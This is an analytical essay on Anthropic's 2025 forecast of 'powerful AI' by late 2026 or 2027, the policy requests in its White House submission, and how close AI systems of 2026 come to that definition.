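# Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 and the policies it asked for

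## Anthropic, the White House consultation of 2025 and the documents at issue

Anthropic is an American company that builds large AI models and sells access to them, chiefly under the name Claude. In a ten-page submission to the White House dated 6 March, Anthropic (2025) forecast that "powerful AI", its term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It also made six requests of the federal government, including tighter controls on the export of AI chips, a federal capacity to test AI models for national security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new electric power for the AI industry by 2027.

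Anthropic put its forecast and its policy requests in one document, so readers may accept or reject the requests based on the forecast alone. Neither is justified without examining each request, because some may depend on the date more than others. A government that expects powerful AI in 2035 might still want to test the models of 2026, but it might want far less electricity by 2027.

### A seller of AI that lobbies on its risks

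Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, previously worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-wrote the 2020 paper on "scaling laws", according to the software developer Willison (2025). He left in 2021 to found Anthropic with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, OpenAI's former vice president for safety and policy, according to *Dario Amodei's Vision*, a profile on the e-Discovery Team, a lawyers' blog. By March 2025 Anthropic described itself as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the United States, with customers ranging from small businesses to federal agencies.

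In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) explained why he emphasizes the dangers of his company's product rather than playing them down. He argued that market forces will deliver the technology and many of its benefits whatever he says, whereas the risks are not settled and human action can greatly change their likelihood, so talking about risks does more to change the outcome than talking about benefits. He added that AI companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists.

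That explains why Anthropic talks about risk, but it has a further reason to lobby. It writes on its policy page that a technology that moves this fast "should not be governed by the industry alone". A company can commit to testing its own models, but it takes a government to bind its competitors, negotiate a treaty or forbid the sale of a chip. Governments are also slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If legislation takes years and AI changes in months, a company that waits until the danger is obvious before asking for rules will be too late.

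In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned that regulation can destroy economic value, often backfires, and coerces people who doubt the risks and who, he conceded, may turn out to be right. He therefore favoured limited rules for now, and stronger ones only if stronger evidence of danger emerged.

All this is coherent, but Anthropic also had a business interest in what it asked for. It needs electricity, sells to federal agencies, and competes with Chinese developers whom chip controls hold back, so at least three of the six requests would have helped its business. That does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to judge each on its argument and give little weight to the company's standing. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, goes much further. It discusses Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the rivalry with China, and argues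 that the company's policy papers and Amodei's essays bear the marks of religious dogma: unquestioned beliefs, appeals to privileged knowledge, and no willingness to consider contrary evidence. The last charge is hard to reconcile with Amodei's concession to the doubters. The charge about privileged knowledge is stronger, because Anthropic claims on its policy page to watch AI from a "front-row seat" and suggests that the public underestimates the pace of progress, and people outside the company cannot check everything it sees.

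### Chips, weights and scaling laws

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To train one, a developer has computers work through enormous quantities of text and practice tasks and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid for the training. Using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference or sampling, and it takes computing power every time.

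Training and running AI models both require AI chips, specialised processors that perform many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. Export controls are US rules that ban, or require a licence for, the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to certain countries, above all China. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and engineers now measure the power needs of the largest data centres in gigawatts.

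The remaining term, scaling laws, is the most important to the forecast. It refers to the observation that AI models improve predictably as their developers add computing power and training data. Amodei illustrates this with invented figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40 percent, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60 percent. Each tenfold rise in spending therefore adds 20 percentage points. If *C* is the training cost in millions of dollars, the share of tasks solved is roughly 20 + 20 log₁₀ *C* percent.

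Two other effects work against that rising price. Better methods and better chips make training cheaper, so a twofold gain in efficiency cuts the cost of the 40 percent model from $10 million to $5 million. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that such gains had reached about fourfold a year. He argued that companies spend the savings on training more capable models because those models are worth so much. Developers also occasionally find a new kind of training to scale. In 2024 this was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The new method was still so cheap that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains.

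A scaling law relates ability to inputs but does not include a date. To predict one, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast companies can buy chips and find the power to run them, and decide what score on which tests would amount to the ability of a Nobel laureate. The forecast's dependence on chips and power explains why both appear in Anthropic's requests. Amodei thinks that an AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that a country that could not get the chips could not build it.

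### The request for comments and Anthropic's answer

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to write an "AI Action Plan". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) opened a public consultation on the plan on 6 February.

The Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025) invited anyone to respond by 15 March, in no more than 15 pages, on any topic in AI policy, and encouraged respondents to propose concrete actions. Its suggested topics included chips, data centres, energy, procurement, national security and export controls, and covered nearly everything Anthropic later raised. The plan's stated aims were to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare private companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. Respondents had to agree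 that the government might reuse their text without attribution. NITRD (2025), the federal office that ran the consultation for OSTP, later published 10,068 responses.

Anthropic's answer has two main headings. Under "Enhancing American National Security" the company asked the government to

- build its own capacity to test AI models, American and foreign, for dangers to national security;
- tighten export controls on chips and place some on model weights;
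- work with AI laboratories to protect their models from theft and misuse.

Under "Promoting American Prosperity" it asked the government to

- set a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027;
- find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and bring AI into it;
- collect better data on the economic effects of AI and prepare for large changes.

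Anthropic wrote its submission with the White House in mind. It opened by endorsing American "dominance and leadership", and apart from export restrictions, it asked for almost nothing that would bind AI companies. Most of the measures are things the government itself would build, buy or count. Anthropic raised compulsory testing only as a conditional requirement. It said developers should have to test their systems for critical national security risks if there is evidence that such risks exist, and the government must first acquire the means to gather and weigh that evidence.

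Many of the other large respondents asked for similar things. Just Security, a law and policy journal, surveyed the submissions and found that OpenAI, Google and several think tanks also called for more energy infrastructure and faster federal adoption of AI, and that most submissions called for a stronger Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that enforces export controls. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted federal law to override state laws on AI. Some respondents disputed points that Anthropic treated as settled, for reasons that don't depend on when powerful AI will arrive. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that existing export controls hurt American firms without meaningfully slowing China, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that hasty federal purchases would waste public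 money on "snake oil".

### The AI Action Plan and Anthropic's verdict on it

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in the plan. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, notes that the goals are nonbinding. A typical entry names an agency to lead a piece of work.

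The White House plan has three pillars, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces their text. The innovation pillar is mostly about removing regulation and spreading the use of AI in government and business. It also includes support for openly released models, retraining for workers and research into how AI models work inside. The infrastructure pillar covers permits for data centres, the electricity grid and chip factories. In the diplomacy and security pillar, the White House proposed to sell American AI to allies, enforce the chip controls against adversaries more strictly, and work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

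Anthropic welcomed the plan on the day it appeared and noted that many of its recommendations reflected the March submission. It praised the faster permits for data centres and power, the support for federal adoption of AI, the research on understanding and controlling AI models, and the commitment to government testing. The administration had just reversed its position on the H20, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and would now allow its sale in China. Anthropic objected and wanted the controls kept. It would also have liked a national transparency requirement for leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and on how they manage catastrophic risks.

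The published texts do not show how much of the plan came from Anthropic. Thousands of others had also responded, some with the same proposals, and the government was free to borrow from any of them without credit. The White House did not adopt a date for powerful AI anywhere in the plan's three pillars; the closest it came was a remark that the most powerful systems may pose novel security risks "in the near future". It thus adopted measures close to several of Anthropic's requests without endorsing Anthropic's forecast. It must have had other reasons for them, which is a first sign that the requests can be supported without accepting the forecast.

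### The documents

Amodei publishes his essays on his own website and in his own name, while the submission and the policy papers speak for the company. The two sets of documents share a vocabulary, but they do not always give the same date in the same words. Their demands also grow over time. In March 2025 Anthropic mainly wanted the government to equip itself; by June 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it was calling for binding audits of frontier models. In order of publication, the documents are these:

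- *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei's essay on the good that powerful AI could do in medicine, economic development and government. It contains the full definition of powerful AI, which Anthropic shortened for the White House.
- *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), written after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. Amodei argues that this made chip controls more important.
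- The submission to OSTP (6 March 2025) and the announcement, a web post in which Anthropic summarised the six requests and worded the date slightly differently.
- *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei's companion essay on the risks. Fortune (2026) led its report with his warning that powerful AI may be the most serious national security threat in a century.
- *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026), in which Anthropic sets out what it thinks the United States and its allies must do to stay ahead of China.
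- *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei's essay on the gap in speed between AI and political institutions. Anthropic published two frameworks alongside it, one on regulating frontier AI and one on job losses.

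## What "powerful AI" means and how near the systems of late 2026 come

Amodei chose the term "powerful AI" because he found the usual one, AGI (artificial general intelligence), imprecise and too associated with science fiction and hype. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he defined powerful AI by six properties, which he repeated word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* fifteen months later. For the White House, Anthropic cut the list to four properties and loosened some of them.

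| Property | Amodei, October 2024 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; writing is no longer an example |
| Computer use | Every interface a remote worker has, with more skill than the most capable humans | Every interface a remote worker has, at no particular level of skill |
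| Length of task | Hours, days or weeks alone, asking for clarification when necessary | Hours, days "or even weeks" alone, asking for clarification and feedback |
| Physical tools | Controls existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | The same, with manufacturing tools added |
| Copies and speed | Millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Absent |
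| Cooperation | Copies work on separate tasks or together, as colleagues would | Absent |

Amodei expected such a system to resemble today's language models, though it might consist of several interacting models. He used "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He set aside the dispute over whether that is one ability or many. Both documents sum up the idea as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

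Amodei has also used shorter descriptions. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". In an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, he compared it to a new country of 10 million people, each of them a Nobel Prize winner in any field you like. By January 2026 he was asking readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any laureate, statesman or technologist. These populations are illustrations and not part of the definition.

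### Which version is hardest to meet

A system must have every property in a definition to qualify as powerful AI, so under the 2024 definition powerful AI cannot arrive before AI systems have met the last of the six properties. Removing or weakening a property can make the arrival date earlier but not later. The March 2025 version is therefore the easiest to meet and the 2024 version the hardest.

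The two definitions differ most on computer use. The 2024 definition requires a model to be more skilled than the most capable humans at anything a person can do remotely, including directing experiments, ordering materials and making videos. A model that did all this about as well as an average assistant would not meet that condition but would meet the one Anthropic gave the government.

The DeepSeek phrase can't be ranked on the same scale because it sets a lower level of ability across a wider range of tasks. Beating almost all humans is easier than beating Nobel laureates, but "almost all things" covers more than most academic fields. A competent all-rounder would meet this definition and fail the other two, while a brilliant mathematician who could not organise a meeting would fail it. Amodei seems not to have intended the difference, because he later calls these systems countries of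 geniuses in the same essay.

It is fair to judge Anthropic's forecast by the definition of powerful AI it gave the government, which is the easiest version to meet. But much of the alarm depends on two properties that definition leaves out, the number of systems and their speed. One system at the level of a Nobel laureate would be useful, while the security threat Amodei describes comes from tens of millions of them, all working faster than their opponents. The forecast, as worded, could therefore prove right about the date while the situation Anthropic warned about was still years away.

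None of the versions includes a test, and the comparison to Nobel Prize winners does not provide one. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, computer science or engineering, three of the four disciplines Anthropic names.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Amodei's first example of what powerful AI could do, proving unsolved mathematical theorems, has come true. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every non-trivial zero of this function has a real part of one-half, which would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

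In the summer of 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at proving the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Two of the company's mathematicians validated the result, and two outside experts examined the paper. Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

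A month later OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) treats the result as a solution to the problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says more narrowly that OpenAI's agents had resolved a forced version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

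On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A written version would have filled more than 250,000 pages.

Nobody was going to read that, so the proof needed a different kind of review. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that his theorem was exactly that statement rather than an easier one. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming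 languages, had accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026) repeated the check and reports, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, and it also passed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but the prize can't be used to test a forecast about 2027. Its rules require at least two years to pass after publication, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

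As far as anyone can tell, the proof is correct. It is harder to establish how much of it was Claude's work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov relied on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, Hindustan Times reports. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, which was the square root of a quantity X in the argument, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it contributed.

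The collaboration took about six weeks. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared it to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", a remark that Mint's *Claude solves mathematical problem that remained unsolved for 160 years* quotes from The New York Times. That seems a fair description, but everything known about how the work was divided comes from Claude's human collaborator, who works for Anthropic and published in the week its shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical reading of it. Because the proof was checked in Lean, its correctness doesn't depend on his motives, but the checks can't show how much of it Claude could have found without him.

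### Fields that have no Lean

Every version of the definition requires ability in most fields, not only mathematics. After mathematics, the best evidence is in programming. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI, and that Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten every applicant who ever took one of Anthropic's engineering tests. These are a company's statements about its own product, though outsiders have at least inspected the 17 million lines of Lean, which are a difficult piece of software.

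For biology, Amodei claimed only that AI was improving at a similar rate, which doesn't establish how capable it already was. One reason to expect mathematics and programming to come first is that mistakes in them can be caught quickly. A checker like Lean can reject a bad step immediately and with little computation, so a model can make many thousands of wrong attempts before finding a proof. A biologist has to wait weeks for cells to grow before learning that a hypothesis is wrong.

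That delay also favours Anthropic. Amodei listed the fixed speed of experiments among the limits on even a very intelligent system. If a model reached the level of a Nobel laureate in biology tomorrow, the evidence might take a year or more to appear. The lack of a biological counterpart to the Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks. Novels are even harder to judge, because no experiment can settle whether one is extremely good, and Anthropic was wise to drop them from the version it sent to the government.

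### Four hours, forty hours

The usual measure of the third property, work that lasts days or weeks, is the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that compares AI models with people on tasks of different lengths. In January 2026 Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with a 50 percent success rate. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

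That is a long way from an employee. Suppose, as a crude model, that an AI system is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task. If it completes half of all tasks that take a person *h* hours, its chance of completing one that takes *t* hours is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). For a 40-hour week this gives:

- about 0.1 percent with a horizon of 4 hours;
- about 18 percent with a horizon of 16 hours;
- 50 percent with a horizon of 40 hours.

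To finish nine out of ten such projects, the system would need a horizon of about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. The assumption underestimates models that notice and repair their mistakes, and the January figure was badly out of date by December. Still, the calculation explains how horizons can be growing very fast while people are right not to leave a model alone with a project for a week.

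Length is also only part of what makes a job hard. Amodei distinguishes between writing all of the code and doing a software engineer's whole job, because engineers also test, install software, manage cloud servers and revise products after people have used them. In June 2026 he wrote that AI produced most of the code at the major AI companies, which by his own distinction does not amount to doing the engineers' jobs.

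### Tools, speed and numbers

The mathematics of 2026 gives a little evidence about computer use. Rubinstein ran his check on his university's servers with Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets the model work on a computer through typed commands, and he kept a log of the problems that came up. This was real work on a computer, but the interface was text, which suits a language model best, so it is not evidence that a model can handle video, a mouse and a telephone call as well as the best human could.

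The requirement to control physical tools is easier to meet than it appears. Anthropic asked only that the system be able to control laboratory equipment, robots and machines "through digital connections". A model that can operate the computer attached to an instrument meets that wording, even if the experiment is poor. The 2024 definition is hardly stricter on this point, so the harder requirements are the system's intellect and computer skills.

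Speed was the first condition to be met. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explained that 10 to 100 times human speed was roughly the speed of the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. He expected this to hold because better chips would offset the slowness of larger models. At those speeds, a single copy running without a break for six weeks would get through between one and twelve years of human reading and writing. That makes the Riemann proof slightly less surprising, though still as impressive. Reading quickly does not by itself mean making discoveries quickly.

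The condition on the number of copies is further from being met. Amodei requires enough capacity to run millions of copies of the model on the chips that trained it. He expected data centres of that size around 2027, so by his own estimate the condition would not be met in 2026. The largest effort on record in mathematics, OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, used 10,000 AI systems and cost $15 million, according to figures from The Guardian repeated in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. At the same price of $1,500 per system, a million systems would cost $1.5 billion, which the leading companies could afford for something they wanted badly enough. OpenAI's project is also relevant to cooperation, since all the systems worked on one problem, though the figures do not show whether they divided it up as human colleagues would.

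### A prover of theorems that needs a supervisor

A system that proves new theorems but cannot run a week-long project unaided is not powerful AI under the 2024 definition, because it lacks the third property. The March 2025 version also excludes it, though slightly less clearly, since Anthropic wrote "or even weeks" and an advocate for the system could claim that days are enough. The DeepSeek phrase excludes it too, because most jobs consist of projects and very few involve proving theorems.

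It is hard to judge whether a system works "unaided" because every full version of the definition lets it ask for clarification, as an employee would. An employee who asks which of two customers matters more is still doing the job. If the manager has to supply the central idea, the employee lacks insight, which counts against the definition's requirement of a Nobel laureate's intellect. If the manager has to check every few hours that the work is on course, that counts against a separate requirement, the ability to work alone.

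Alpöge's help was at least partly of the first kind. He steered the research towards a promising approach, as IBTimes Australia reports, and found the substitute for Stepanov's technique. By the end he was more like a client who could not follow the details of the work. His published account includes much less about the second kind of help, such as how often he restarted Claude, corrected it or threw away its work. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether Claude has the third property, the ability to work alone for weeks.

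Claude failed in its summer attempt on the hypothesis, when it had a one-line instruction, and succeeded in the autumn under Alpöge's supervision. His announcement did not specify which version of Claude he used, and a better model would explain the change as well as good supervision would. The comparison therefore suggests only that guidance may have mattered a great deal.

A system that reliably ran month-long office projects but never discovered anything would also fall short of the definition, though it would change far more people's working lives than a proof with no immediate practical use. Amodei has argued that such unevenness may not matter in the end, because AI is advancing fairly uniformly in every direction. But it matters a good deal for when powerful AI arrives, because a system that is superb at five of the properties and poor at the sixth does not meet the definition.

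### Whether it has arrived

The case that powerful AI is here, or only months away, is strongest under the wording of March 2025. AI systems now contribute to solving mathematical problems that no one had solved before. They write most of the code at the companies that build them and already work at the required speed, and the wording does not require any number of copies. The remaining requirement is long, independent work, where progress has been fast. The companies also have better models than the public can use. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that their internal models are advancing too quickly to be safely released or even trained further, according to an Axios report republished as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", as quoted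 in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The fact that daily life looks much the same doesn't rule out powerful AI. Amodei expects many of the social effects to come a few years after the technology, so a country of geniuses could exist for some time before it showed up in economic statistics.

The first evidence that current systems fall short is that the same people nearly all describe powerful AI as still to come. In June Amodei wrote that it was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". Anthropic's employees believe that superintelligent AI will arrive soon, and Wang expected forthcoming models to be able to automate AI research. These people have seen the unreleased systems and have a commercial reason to announce success, yet none of them has claimed that an existing system meets the definition.

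The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from the field where results are easiest to check, and from a success that a company's own mathematician chose to publish. One proof shows that a result was possible with that supervisor on that problem. It does not establish a success rate, and a single best result is often a poor guide to usual performance.

Explanation is also lagging behind proof. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. Alpöge drew his summary of Claude's part from a machine-written one, and warned that his summary "might make zero sense". A week is very little time to digest such a proof, but one would expect a Nobel-level colleague to be able to explain what it had done.

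As of December 2026, AI systems probably do not yet qualify as powerful AI. On the public evidence, they meet the standard for intellect in mathematics and perhaps in programming, but nobody has shown that they meet it in most disciplines or can work unsupervised for weeks. They could meet the March 2025 version of the definition by the end of 2027. The 2024 version, which requires more skill than the best humans at everything a remote worker does, looks considerably further off.

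A trial of ordinary hard work might settle whether a system counts as powerful AI, though a better mathematics score would not. Outside experts in fields such as biology, engineering, programming and mathematics would each set a batch of unpublished projects that take a leading specialist several weeks. The system would receive the same brief as a new colleague and could ask questions, and the organisers would record every human intervention. Judges would then compare its results with those of specialists without knowing which were which, and count the failures along with the successes. If the system matched the specialists in most of the fields, it would meet Anthropic's definition of March 2025 for practical purposes. As an easier first step, Anthropic could already publish the full record of Alpöge's six weeks with Claude, so that other mathematicians could see who had which idea.

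## What Anthropic has said about the date, and on what grounds

Between October 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a date for powerful AI in six documents and at least one long interview. The interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came out on 13 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) quotes the sentence about timing. Where a statement gives a number of years, the last column of the table counts from the month Amodei made it.

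| Date and source | Exact words | Kind of claim | Implied window |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026" | Earliest date | From 2026, with no end |
| January 2025, Amodei on DeepSeek | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | Most likely date | January 2026 to December 2027 |
| March 2025, Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Earliest date | From late 2026, with no end |
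| March 2025, the same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Firm prediction | By 20 January 2029, when President Trump's term ends |
| March 2025, Anthropic, announcement | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Firm expectation | About October 2026 to March 2027 |
| January 2026, Amodei | "a decent chance" of arrival in 1–2 years | Real possibility | January 2027 to January 2028 |
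| January 2026, the same essay | "a very strong chance it comes in the next few" | Near-prediction | By about 2029, if "few" means three years |
| February 2026, interview in Fortune | "a country of geniuses in the data center in one to two years" | Real possibility ("could have") | February 2027 to February 2028 |
| June 2026, Amodei | "for only a year or two longer" | Likely, if scaling laws continue | June 2027 to June 2028 |

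### "Could", "most likely" and "will"

A forecaster who names a year for an event can mean very different things by it. It may be the earliest year they think the event could happen, the single year they consider most probable, or the year by which they firmly predict it will have happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 25 percent in 2027, 20 percent in 2028, 15 percent in 2029 and 30 percent later or never. She can truthfully say that it could come as early as 2026 and that 2027 is the most likely year. But she cannot truthfully say that she expects it by early 2027, because she thinks there is a 65 percent chance that it won't have arrived even by the end of that year.

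Amodei's sentence of January 2025 is ambiguous in this way. "Most likely to happen in 2026-2027" may mean that those two years are likelier than any other two, or that powerful AI will probably have arrived by the end of 2027. He seems to have meant the second, because the rest of the essay describes the worlds in which the United States and China might find themselves "in 2026-2027" and says little about what happens if the technology comes later.

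The phrases he used in January 2026 are vaguer. One reader could take "a decent chance" to mean 20 percent and another 50 percent, and a government deciding how much to spend would want to know which he meant.

### Two forecasts on one day

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge" from late 2026 or 2027, and cited current research trajectories. In the announcement on its website, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a window of about six months, and credited the forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei had made a weaker claim in the essay, that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

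Someone at the company may have summarised the letter carelessly. But a web post is easier to quote than a ten-page letter, and an official who read only the post would have seen a much bolder forecast than the one Anthropic formally submitted.

In the submission's introduction, Anthropic also wrote, without qualification, that powerful AI technology "will be built during this Administration". The definition of powerful AI comes a page later, so the company may have been using the term loosely. If it meant the term strictly, it was telling the government that powerful AI was possible from late 2026 and certain by January 2029. That longer window fits another passage in the submission, where Anthropic anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years. The claim about the Administration is the easiest of all the statements to hold the company to, because the Administration's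 term has a fixed end date.

### Whether the forecast slipped

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", and presented this as a repetition of what he had written in *Machines of Loving Grace* fifteen months earlier, in October 2024. Two years from October 2024 is October 2026, while two years from January 2026 is January 2028. In June 2026 he again spoke of "a year or two", which extends to June 2028. If he had kept to the January window, he would have said in June that powerful AI was seven to nineteen months away.

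On this evidence, the forecast slipped, with the earliest date moving from 2026 into 2027 and the latest from the announcement's early 2027 to mid-2028. SmarterX, an AI news and training company, reports a wider range from the February interview, a personal hunch of one to three years. Three years from that interview would be a few weeks after the end of Trump's term.

The other reading is that Amodei always gave an earliest date, and that nothing has slipped. A claim that something could happen as early as 2026 does not become false when 2026 ends without it. He allowed for a later date in 2024 and again in January 2026, when he wrote that powerful AI could be "considerably further out". "A year or two" is an approximate phrase that people don't revise every month. In the January essay, he also asks the reader to imagine a country of geniuses appearing in about 2027, a year also given in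 the submission.

The second reading is mostly right for Amodei's essays, though the earliest date has clearly moved by some months. It does not apply to the announcement, in which Anthropic said what it expected. No known system had met the definition by December 2026, but that forecast could still come true if one does by about the end of March 2027.

The essays would also deserve only modest credit if powerful AI arrived in 2027, because the defence of them makes their forecast compatible with arrival in 2032 or 2040 as well. In the February interview Amodei said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of two years in either direction is wider than most of the windows in the table.

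### The argument from scaling

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the timing of powerful AI deserves an essay of its own, and he has not published one. His short version has two parts, and the main one runs roughly like this:

1. As developers add computing power and training tasks, AI systems get predictably better at nearly every cognitive skill that anyone can measure.
2. Developers will keep adding both at something like the present rate.
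3. The pattern will hold at larger scales, as it has for a decade.
4. At that rate, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

He concedes that the third premise is uncertain. If it holds, he thinks that the wait "cannot possibly be more than a few years".

Amodei has believed something like this since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he summarised it for Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little and only about seven things matter a lot. They are the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that can keep driving improvement at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable.

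Patel objected that the public evidence for scaling came from the older kind of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and that he knew of no published scaling law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that other companies had published results for mathematics contests in which scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so that each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks, but outsiders can check only the published results.

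The word "everything" in the conclusion also needs support, because a model that practises mathematics might improve only at mathematics. Amodei answers by analogy with OpenAI's early language models. The first, GPT-1, learned from a narrow set of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks. The analogy is sensible, but it rests on one earlier case, and the successes of 2026 are still concentrated in the fields where practice began.

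Drawing on the computer scientist Rich Sutton, Patel also objected that a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, computing power and specially built exercises to master Excel or a web browser. Having to build such exercises, he argued, suggests that developers are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei accepted that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words, far more than any person sees, but he guessed that it doesn't matter. He suggested that training supplies some of what evolution has already given people, and that a trained model learns quickly from whatever text it has in front of it. That reply is good enough for a task whose materials fit into one very long document, but it is less convincing for a job that a person learns through months of mistakes, and the definition of powerful AI requires work that goes on for weeks.

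### From a curve to a date

Even if all of this is right, the year depends on how fast the inputs grow. The invented figures Amodei used to explain scaling laws illustrate how much. In them, every tenfold increase in training spending adds 20 percentage points on a test. Suppose the best model scores 60 percent and the goal is 100. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that better methods made each dollar 1.68 times as effective every year, and by January 2025 he guessed that the yearly gain from all sources was about fourfold. The threefold growth in spending in the last row is an arbitrary example.

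| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in spending | Points gained per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times | None | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 4 times | None | 12.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 times | 3 times | 21.6 | 1.9 |

The scaling law is the same in every row, but the wait ranges from under two years to almost nine. Someone who fully accepts scaling laws can therefore still reject 2027 if they doubt that efficiency or spending will grow so quickly.

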